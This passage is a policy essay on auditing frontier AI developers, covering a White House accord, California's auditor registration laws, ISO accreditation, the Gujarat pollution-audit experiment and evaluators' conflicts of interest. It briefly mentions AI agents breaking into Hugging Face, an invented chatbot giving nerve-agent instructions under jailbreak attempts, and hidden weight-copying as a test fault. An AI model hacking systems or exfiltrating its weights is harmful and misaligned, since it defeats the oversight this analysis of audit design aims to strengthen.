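A disaster at one AI developer could bring strict laws on all of them, which gives Anthropic a reason to care about safety at xAI. But xAI doesn't have to pay for Anthropic's accidents, and it might gain customers from them. Nuclear utilities seldom stood to gain customers from each other's accidents. Nvidia is in a different position again because it mainly sells chips.

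The lack of a comparison seems the most serious gap after the lack of a regulator. Whether its audit was thorough or superficial, a developer can say that an independent evaluator has assessed its controls, as the accord asks. This gives careful companies little credit and protects careless ones, as Responsible Care protected the worst polluters.

Another worry is the auditor's task, which is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what is intended, an auditor can pass controls that work as designed but are too weak, as under the Illinois Act. The chemical industry's certifiers had much the same job, and emissions did not change in response to their visits. The accord does include one promise about results, that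 companies will ensure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways. A single confirmed hack of this kind would show that a company had broken the promise.

Supporters can fairly answer that a one-page agreement has no room for an auditing manual. It gave six companies a common public commitment in one day, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois cannot begin until 2028. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The National Law Review also praises the structure. A general duty to have controls that work, and to let outsiders test them, may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. Reporting the results to independent directors also means that someone other than the managers racing to release a product will see them.

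Supporters also see the accord as a first draft of a law, because it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Several signatories have since gone beyond it by inviting evaluators to work inside their offices. The accord included an outside check from the start, while Responsible Care took about 15 years to require one.

Critics doubt that the companies will keep a burdensome promise when there is no penalty for breaking it. Months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues warned against letting AI companies "grade their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. The National Law Review observes that the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. The accord could also do harm if legislators treated it as a reason to wait. The chemical association's original purpose, in 1872, was to protect its members from regulation, and an industry that can point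 to its own auditors can argue more strongly against government auditors.

The critics have the better case about the accord as it stands, because it meets only the first of the four conditions, and that one imperfectly. But much of what is missing would be easy to add. The signatories already plan to meet, so they could have their auditors grade every company on one scale and show the grades to all the chief executives at one of those meetings. That would copy the part of INPO that needs no law, without revealing how anyone's models work, though competition lawyers would want to see the rules first. Insurers might eventually ask for the grades too. However, a company with a bad grade could still leave the accord, and only a government can prevent that.

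### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have something like a trade association for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes reports on good practice, including how to test whether models can help with biological weapons, and has helped fund outside research. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

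That is useful work, and sharing lessons between companies is a large part of what INPO does. If one developer finds a way to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, the others can check their own models before a criminal tries it. Developers have a selfish reason to take part, as chemical companies did with accidents.

The forum does not inspect its members, grade them or report them to a regulator. It is not set up to decide whether a member's safety claim is true, and it cannot fine a member whose claim is false. A developer could sit on its committees, help write its advice on testing and then release a model without following that advice. Other members might find out and complain, but they compete with that developer for customers and staff, and they have no agreed way to stop it.

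## Licensing and accrediting auditors

The White House accord calls for each company to have an independent auditor but lets the company decide who counts as one. Illinois requires a competent auditor, but no official has to confirm that competence before the audit starts. Older industries rarely leave this decision to the company being audited. A firm that wants a widely recognised certificate has to use a certifier that an accreditation body has examined.

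### The accreditation chain

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that it had earned a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work with AI. Schellman, an American audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. Other countries accept the Board's accreditations because it belongs to an international recognition agreement.

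| Link | Standard it has to meet | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier |
| Certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | A national accreditation body |
| National accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Teams from other accreditation bodies |
| International recognition agreement | Its members' own rules | Nobody above it |

The certifier reads the company's policies and then visits to see whether staff follow them. It checks that the company has assessed the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, made somebody responsible for those risks, and corrected the faults found in its own reviews. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year in between.

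The accreditation body reads a sample of the certifier's files, checks its auditors' qualifications and sends assessors to watch them conduct audits. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier may not sell advice on management systems, and whoever decides to grant a certificate can't have taken part in the audit. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules on what auditors of AI management systems need to know and how to calculate the length of an audit. It came out in July 2025, six months after Anthropic received its certificate.

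Accreditation bodies, in turn, examine one another. They accept each other's decisions under an agreement that the International Accreditation Forum ran until a successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over in January 2026. The highest level of oversight is therefore peer review, a little like that of the nuclear operators' institute.

Nobody in this chain has to test a model. Northgate, the invented developer whose chatbot gave nerve-agent instructions in 31 of 200 attempts, could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would have to record the risk, assign it to a manager and review it on schedule. But the standard sets no maximum success rate for such attempts, and the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. The certificate is some evidence that Northgate would notice and respond to a problem, but very weak evidence that its chatbot is safe. For comparison, the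 chemical industry's certified management systems had no discernible effect on emissions.

Other standards apply more directly to the model itself. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, which must show that their methods work and that they know how large their errors are. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. An evaluator such as METR could in principle seek accreditation as a laboratory, but the accreditation assessors would want to see a validated method, and evaluators are still developing theirs.

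### The Ali Enterprises fire

In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. About three weeks later, on 11 September, the factory caught fire and more than 250 people died. Bars covered the windows, and locked doors blocked most of the exits.

RINA, a certifier based in Genoa, issued the factory's SA8000 certificate but left the visits to a local firm called RI&CA. RINA was accredited by Social Accountability Accreditation Services, an American body that began as a department of the organisation that wrote SA8000. Despite these layers of checking, the factory still had bars on its windows, which the auditors could have seen without special expertise.

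In 2020 a Karachi court found that arsonists had started the factory fire in a dispute over extortion money, and sentenced two men to death. The finding does not explain why so many people were trapped inside. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, simulated the fire and concluded in 2018 that better fire precautions would have saved many lives.

The German discount chain KiK, the factory's main customer, agreed in 2016 to pay a further $5.15 million in compensation. A German court dismissed a lawsuit against KiK in 2019 because it was filed too late. Victims' groups complained about RINA to the Italian office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but mediation ended in 2020 without a signed agreement. RINA continued to certify factories elsewhere under SA8000.

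An accreditor that examines an auditor's office in Genoa learns little about the subcontractor who will inspect a factory in Karachi. The same problem will arise in AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia where no single AI auditor has all the necessary experts, which seems unavoidable while biologists and security specialists are so scarce. The entry rules therefore have to cover subcontractors, or the accreditor at least has to watch them work.

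### What a register, a licence and an accreditation can withhold

The keeper of a register of auditors can reject an incomplete form, but being listed shows little about an auditor's ability. A licence is permission to work, so the licensing authority can refuse incompetent applicants and put a bad auditor out of business by revoking its licence. California's Government Operations Agency recommended such licences in its November report, but they are not law. A certifier that loses its accreditation can usually keep selling certificates, but it will lose customers who insist on accredited ones.

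California's two laws of 9 September 2026 do not fit neatly into these categories. Mondaq describes a lower tier of compulsory registration under AB 1405 and an upper tier of voluntary designation as an independent verification organization (IVO) under SB 813.

| Arrangement | Grounds for refusing an applicant | What the authority can withdraw | Whether an auditor can work without it |
|---|---|---|---|
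| AB 1405 registration | None listed, beyond the information the applicant must supply | The registration | Not on covered audits, from 2029 |
| SB 813 designation | Failure to meet the state's criteria | The designation | Yes |
| ISO/IEC accreditation | Failure to meet the standard for certifiers | The accreditation | Usually, but without accredited certificates |

### AB 1405

AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether Anthropic follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish. It probably excludes testing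 whether Anthropic's model can do a week of research, so much of what evaluators do now could continue without registration.

To register, an auditor submits its name, its certifications, a description of its services in no more than 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies. It may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The registration requirements do not include showing that the auditor can find a fault in an AI system.

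The law puts its demands on the auditor's conduct after registration. A registered auditor must not:

- have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself;
- evaluate a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company;
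- assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Individual auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the company while they take part in the audit. An earlier draft barred them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards as well. Under the final text, an auditor could negotiate a job with the company and start it within days of signing the report. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between auditors and companies. The lack of one for auditors joining companies matters because an auditor who hopes for a well-paid job can soften a report before anyone has mentioned the job.

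People in this field change jobs quickly. By the time Ziosi and her co-authors published their guide to California's frontier AI law in November 2026, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the state's emergency office, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, according to the guide's notes. They were not auditors and broke no rule, but auditors will come from the same small group.

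The remaining 12-month rule is narrow. An engineer who leaves OpenAI can audit Anthropic the next day, and can even audit a part of OpenAI she had nothing to do with. This narrowness is mostly good, because a blanket ban on developers' former staff would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

The rule against auditing one's own work may cause more problems for evaluators. Apollo, for example, has already worked with OpenAI on scheming and is now due to assess OpenAI's claims. If a covered audit involved judging an evaluation that Apollo had materially designed for OpenAI, AB 1405 would require a different auditor.

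AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to describe the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, suggest fixes for each deficiency where appropriate, and state whether the company has followed its internal safety protocols within that scope. The report must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This last requirement is probably the most useful for frontier AI, because the report will show if a company refused access to a system. However, the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to send it to the state or publish it. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

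The law treats licensed accountants differently. It deems them to meet the independence, competence and report requirements if they follow their profession's standards and their report covers the required subjects. Complaints against them go to the California Board of Accountancy, which already has procedures for disciplining them. These rules could bring large, well-funded firms into a field that badly needs staff. The profession's standards require accountants to be competent for the work, but a board that regulates accountants may struggle to recognise an incompetent test of a model's safeguards.

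Under AB 1405, the agency can remove any registered auditor that breaks the law, after giving it written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the violation or contest the removal. Enrolling is almost as easy as joining an ordinary register, but from 2029 a removed auditor could no longer sell covered audits, much as if it had lost a licence.

### SB 813

Under SB 813, an auditor must submit evidence of its qualifications, along with the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, before the agency can recognise it as an IVO. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses. An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

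The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include misrepresentations in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and "lapses in cybersecurity". The cybersecurity ground might have raised questions about METR in 2026, when attackers stole one of its access keys. This ground is sensible, but a careless agency could use it to punish evaluators for disclosing attacks promptly.

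An IVO that lost its designation could still audit if it stayed on the AB 1405 register where the law required it. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The benefits are state recognition and possibly some help to the developer in a lawsuit.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, complained before the bill passed that it contained "few objective minimum qualifications" for an IVO. That criticism still applies to the final law. "Sufficient technical expertise" could mean two engineers or fifty, and the agency must consider the listed criteria but need not require applicants to meet each one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, presents this flexibility as an advantage. It is an advantage if the agency employs people who can tell a good method from a bad one. Otherwise, the agency will tend to count degrees and years of experience because those are easy to check.

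The agency has to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are realistic, but they also work for the companies that future IVOs will assess, so they should not make the final decision on the criteria.

### The deadlines

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the register. Newsom's executive order of 18 September moved both deadlines forward. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must now publish the application requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete the key work on the register by 1 December 2027. Mondaq gives 1 May for the register in one passage and 1 December in its list of deadlines. December is almost certainly right, because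 it matches Asianet Newsable's account and May is the date for the IVO criteria.

The order can hurry officials, but the statute sets 1 January 2029 as the start of the ban on unregistered audits. Registration will therefore be voluntary for about 13 months before then. The 1 May 2027 date is for publishing the criteria, not for designating anyone, so Illinois developers looking for an auditor in January 2028 may find only a few IVOs, or none.

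California has written rules for auditors before requiring any developer to hire one. BSA objected to this order and wanted legislators to decide first where independent verification was necessary. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step towards audit requirements, and she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, the order seems sensible, because requiring audits before there are enough auditors is likely to lead to exemptions or bad audits. But auditors have less reason to spend money on qualifying while nobody has to hire them.

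### Too few auditors or too many weak ones

Strict entry rules can keep out people the regime needs. Suppose eight developers each need an audit that takes six specialists three months. If the audits are spread evenly over the year, two run at a time and 12 specialists are enough. If they all start in January, the work needs 48. If only 20 people passed the entry exam, they could handle the first schedule, but under the second, five of the eight developers would have to wait. Staggering the dates can therefore relieve a shortage without lowering the entry standard. The Illinois Act starts the audit duty for every existing large developer on the same day, but it sets no deadline for finishing, so auditors can spread out the work somewhat.

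Fees can also keep out good auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law allows registration fees up to the reasonable cost of administering the register. If fees covered an annual cost of $5 million, 500 registered auditors would pay $10,000 each, while 50 would pay $100,000 each. METR could afford the higher fee, but a university team might not. The state could avoid this by charging small auditors less or paying part of the cost itself.

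Loose rules, by contrast, let weak auditors onto the official register. An auditor that can't find problems is cheaper to run than one that can, and a developer that wants a clean report may prefer it. If the weak auditor is registered, the developer can truthfully advertise that a state-registered auditor checked its claims. The auditor can be lenient without lying or discussing it with the developer, by choosing an easy sample and following its operating procedure. Competition makes this worse, because a strict auditor loses clients to lenient ones and has to decide whether to become lenient too.

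*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names Gillian Hadfield as one of four advisers. She has long argued that governments should license private regulators and let them compete. Her proposal relies on the government to judge those regulators by results. Without that, an open market rewards the regulators that scrutinize companies least.

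For frontier AI, the damage from a lenient auditor is harder to undo than the damage from a delay. Regulators can see when an audit is late, and can publish the delay or give the developer a provisional status, but they cannot tell a false clean report from a true one by reading it. This is a reason to be strict about who may lead an audit of a frontier developer. It does not justify holding the rest of the team, or auditors of hiring software, to the same standard.

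Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. A new firm might start by checking access logs at one developer, earn an endorsement in biological risks after hiring two biologists, and lead a full audit only after working under an experienced auditor. This would let new firms enter the field, and a regulator could reserve the hardest work for the few organisations able to do it.

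Under one proposal, evaluators would set up the accreditation programme, so established firms could write requirements that only they can meet. The proposal calls for a separate "auditor of auditors", with government approval of its standards. This body would limit that risk if it also had a say over the entry requirements. Every report would also have to state the auditor's accreditation tier. Otherwise a developer could hire an auditor from the lowest tier and describe it simply as "accredited".

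Whoever runs the programme should test applicants on actual work, much as testing laboratories measure the same sample and compare results. An examiner could build a small imitation of a developer's systems, hide ten known faults in it, such as an unlisted backup program that copies model weights, and see how many each applicant finds. A three-person start-up that found nine would deserve a licence more than a famous firm that found four. The faults would have to change each round so that earlier applicants couldn't sell the answers to later ones.

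## Choosing and paying the auditor

A licensing exam can show that an auditor is able to find nine planted faults out of ten, but not how many it will report when the developer chooses it, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Working with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, they changed that arrangement for a random half of the factories in their study and measured the effects on audit reports and pollution.

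### Audits that sold for less than they cost

The High Court of Gujarat introduced compulsory pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to keep factories within the legal limits. Each year, a factory with high pollution potential had to hire a certified private firm to audit it. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled waste water and chimney smoke, and sent their readings to the factory and the state's pollution board.

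The system had strict rules on paper. An audit team needed four members, with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certification, and its reports for other clients could become void. A factory that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

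But the factory still chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. The three-year limit forced it to change audit firms, but it could pick another lenient one. The board considered the reports so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, which made it unlikely to catch an audit firm that lied. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up, but they lost.

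The low fees were a strong hint that something was wrong. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 Indian rupees (INR), or $480, for an audit. Most of the factories in the study made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly INR 40,000, so an auditor who did all the work for the average fee would have lost about INR 16,000. Some audit reports were said to sell for as little as INR 10,000. The obvious way to make money at those prices was to skip some measurements and make up plausible numbers.

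Auditors tended to report plausible numbers just below the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors working under the old system placed 73 per cent of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Independent technicians who measured the same chimneys found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7 per cent over the limit.

### The experiment

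The study covered all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that qualified for this kind of audit. The researchers put 233 of them under new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat INR 45,000 for each audit, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small margin.
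- Technicians from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. These backchecks were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the audit. The colleges did not audit this class of factory, so they were not judging their competitors.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how accurate its readings had been, judged against the backchecks.

Under the second-year scale, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned INR 35,000 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the most accurate half INR 52,500. If every auditor did the same number of audits, the average fee was INR 45,000, the same as the first year's flat fee, so the scheme rewarded accuracy without raising the total spent on fees. An auditor in the bottom group earned a third less per audit than one in the top group, which is a serious loss in a business with small margins.

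Late in the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare audit reports from both groups of factories with independent measurements. The auditors under the old rules had no warning of these checks, and the results did not affect their pay.

Under the old rules, 56 per cent of the technicians' readings were within the legal limits, compared with about 85 per cent of the readings the auditors reported. About 29 of every 100 auditor readings were therefore false reports of compliance. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

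In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the factories covered by the new rules, so the rules did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. Extra profit is also a poor explanation, because the average fee rose by INR 21,000, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who began to do the work properly spent about INR 26,000 more.

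The factories also polluted less under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so its size differs between pollutants. For one common measure of how much oxygen waste water removes from a river, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

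The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence about false reports. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The fall was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. The estimated fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against a cap because those factories had long records of violations. They estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

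The reform also left some problems unsolved. About 30 per cent of factories filed no audit in a given year, with no significant difference between the two groups. Some had a good reason, such as having closed, but others risked not filing. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39 per cent of soot and dust readings as just below the limit, while the technicians found only 14 per cent in that range.

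### Why nobody can say which change worked

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the backchecks or the pay for accuracy. There were too few factories to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that higher fees, backchecks or random assignment would work alone. If a government only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money and continue making up readings. If it only added backchecks, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency, because factories would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment would remove that incentive, but an auditor assigned at a fee below the cost of the work would still have to skimp on it.

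There is tentative evidence that accuracy pay and backchecks each mattered. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible for accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have contributed. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules after the technicians had recently backchecked another of their clients, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

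A government that adopts only the central pool therefore cannot be sure of getting Gujarat's results. The experiment also did not test how to finance a pool permanently, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Two years may have been too short for auditors and technicians to start colluding, a danger that Duflo and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rating agencies with more to lose

A valuable reputation may not make a large, well-known auditor behave better than the firms in Gujarat. Credit rating agencies had such reputations before the 2008 financial crisis. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Jefferson Public Radio that before the crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She fears that AI audits will repeat the mistake.

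Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at a single agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies being rated. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

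Unlike the Gujarat study, these studies were not experiments, and the two agencies in the second may have differed in other ways. But the results are what we would expect if the hope of future business affects judgement, even at well-known firms. The first study also suggests that it helps to separate the people who judge a client from those who sell to it.

American reforms mostly let clients keep choosing who checks them. In 2002, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, supported a rule requiring listed companies to change auditors regularly, but it was not adopted. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement requiring rating agencies to be paid upfront. An agency paid upfront keeps its fee even if it gives a low rating, but it may still lose the client's future business.

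The Illinois audit law and California's SB 813 both forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but they leave a gap by letting the developer choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on such fees necessary but insufficient, since an auditor may believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

### The conflicts of AI evaluators

Accenture, which Anthropic pays to test its safeguards, has the most familiar kind of conflict of interest. It also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If its evaluators embarrass Anthropic, Accenture could lose that business as well as the evaluation contract. The press releases announcing the evaluation did not mention this possible conflict. Nobody has shown that it has affected Accenture's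 findings, but the study of the rating agency suggests at least barring anyone who sells Anthropic's tools from supervising the evaluators or editing their reports.

Some financial rules treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the auditor's yearly fees. A large consultancy like Accenture would probably pass that test easily, even with the second contract. A specialist would struggle, because even if all its clients paid equally, it would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent and 11 to keep each below 10 per cent. There are hardly that many frontier developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI audits may need a higher threshold, or that specialists could take other kinds of work.

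An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will want to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Such disclosures are useful because readers can hardly infer this pressure from accounts that show no payments.

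Shares may be harder to deal with than fees. Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, often because they used to work there. If an evaluator holds $2 million of a developer's shares, a critical report that lowered their value by 1 per cent would cost her $20,000. She may not be able to sell them quickly, because many developers are private companies. There is little reason to exclude evaluators who hold only a tiny stake through a pension or index fund.

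Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with direct shares in a developer from leading an audit of it, and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They would also let people who had recently left a developer work on narrow technical questions under an independent leader. This seems a reasonable compromise while so few people have the right skills, but the leader must know enough to notice when a colleague with shares has slanted an answer in the developer's favor.

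An auditor's employees can have a conflict of interest even if they hold no financial stake in a developer, because they may want to work for one later. Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR has to compete with frontier developers for staff. Having worked for a developer in the past is a more ambiguous sign of a conflict. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI, but she told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been one of its most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside.

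AI evaluation may also have a problem with cheap audits, as Gujarat did. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester said his team would need to buy information about unpublished software flaws to test models' hacking skills responsibly. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test using ten could cost $500,000 to $1 million before paying anyone to run it. Brundage and colleagues estimate roughly the same price for an entire moderate-level audit. When the tester raised the problem, one frontier company told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

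Even without understanding the tests in detail, a regulator could watch for signs that an auditor had invented results. It would need an estimate of what each kind of audit costs and a record of what the developer paid. A price far below the estimated cost would be a good reason to ask which tests the auditor had run. It would not prove that the auditor had invented anything, since donors might be covering the difference or the auditor might be unusually efficient.

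### What each remedy would fix

Siegel-Singh, like Anthropic, wants evaluators to be paid from pooled funds. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a September 2026 letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups access and to use evaluators that keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. These proposals and the others in the table would address different conflicts.

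| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | The auditor's fee no longer comes directly from the company it audits | Companies can stop contributing, and may still choose the auditor |
| Compulsory levy on developers | The money is steady, and a developer cannot withhold it after a bad report | Somebody must set the fee and choose the auditor |
| Assignment by the state | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor or refuse to rehire a strict one | Shares, future jobs, and officials who may choose badly |
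| Philanthropy | The auditor needs no money from the industry | Dependence on developers for access, and on donors for money |
| Unpaid work | No fee can influence the finding | Somebody else must cover the cost, and the auditor may still want to be invited back |
| Cooling-off period between jobs | The auditor cannot move straight to the company it has just judged | Fees, shares and access; fewer people may want the work |

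Philanthropy has been a workable way to fund auditors. Donations from foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute let METR refuse company money. In August 2026, METR helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and told CNBC that OpenAI had not paid it. Donors can also fund methods that no company has yet asked for.

But donors can stop giving, and they can also bias an evaluator's findings. A foundation that gives because it thinks AI is dangerous may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. An evaluator hoping for another grant could then feel pressure to exaggerate the risks, much as one hoping for another contract could feel pressure to understate them. Donations to METR also save rich companies the cost of having their own products examined, which is a questionable use of charity once audits become routine.

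Unlike METR, Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. Both have a point. A field that relies on free labour will have trouble growing or attracting people without generous donors, but a fee from the company being audited makes a report easier to doubt. A levy would largely settle the disagreement, since the industry would pay but no developer could decide what a particular auditor earned.

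The sums need not be large. If eight developers had combined revenue of $50 billion and the state wanted to spend $10 million a year on auditing them, a levy of 0.02 per cent of their revenue would raise the money. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would pay $4 million and one with $1 billion would pay $200,000, even if their audits cost about the same. The large developer might complain that it was paying for its competitor's audit. One answer is that a dangerous failure at the smaller company could hurt the larger one too.

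According to CalMatters, California's experts recommended a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, with the proceeds going to CalCompute, a public computing service. The surcharge would make thorough audits more expensive, so developers would have a reason to buy smaller ones unless the state fixed the scope. It would also raise no money for auditing. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise money without either problem.

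Brundage and colleagues see promise in having insurers pay the auditor, because an insurer that expects to cover a developer's losses wants an accurate estimate of them. This could work well for ordinary hacking or data theft. It would work less well for an extremely large disaster, because policies usually cap payouts and the insurer would not bear most of the loss. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

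Assigning auditors is the biggest change for developers, and those that now choose good auditors might be assigned worse ones. A random draw, for example, might have given Anthropic a worse auditor than METR. But the state could assign auditors only for compulsory audits and leave developers free to invite anyone else they liked.

In a version of the Gujarat scheme for AI, a regulator might therefore estimate the cost of an audit and collect a levy to pay for it. For each developer, the regulator would remove auditors with serious conflicts of interest from the list, then draw one of the remaining names at random. The auditor would get a fixed fee, and a second body would repeat some of its work. Cooling-off periods would still be necessary, because neither the levy nor the draw would stop an auditor from hoping for a job at the developer.

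### Where Gujarat is a poor guide

Gujarat had 42 audit firms and hundreds of factories in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes testing frontier AI together had only a few hundred full-time staff. If four organisations could lead a full audit of a certain developer, but one designed the developer's tests, another sells it consulting and a third's proposed audit leader owns shares in it, only one organisation would be left for the random draw. The regulator would then have to accept that auditor, relax a rule or wait.

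Auditors in a small field also deal with the same few developers repeatedly. A state-assigned auditor would not need Northgate, the invented developer, to rehire it. But if the auditor relied on free use of Northgate's models for its other research, Northgate could still put pressure on it by threatening to end that access. The regulator could reduce this pressure by paying for the model use that an audit requires, though it could hardly pay for all of the auditor's other work.

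The small number of AI evaluators might be an advantage. Duflo and colleagues note that reputation gives auditors a stronger reason to be accurate when there are few of them, because a scandal at one would be hard to miss and hard to survive. They add that recent American experience shows reputation is not enough without a regulator. AI evaluators may care more about their reputations than rating agencies did, since several exist mainly to reduce the risks they examine, but relying on that would be unwise as commercial firms enter the market.

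Learning a client's systems takes longer at an AI developer than at a textile plant. A new auditor could spend most of its first year finding out where the developer keeps its records and which of its many models matter. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated fields such as financial auditing, and the same makes sense for AI. A three-year term would let the auditor use what it had learned. But the auditor could also become friendly with the developer's staff in that time, so the regulator should fix the term in advance and not let the developer ask for an extension.

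The hardest part of the scheme to copy is paying auditors for accuracy. Two technicians can sample the same pipe with the same equipment, then compare their readings with each other and with a legal limit. No instrument measures whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, and two honest auditors might disagree because one is better at tricking the model or because the developer changed the model between their visits. If the regulator cut an auditor's pay whenever a second team reached a different conclusion, auditors would learn to write what they expected the second team to write.

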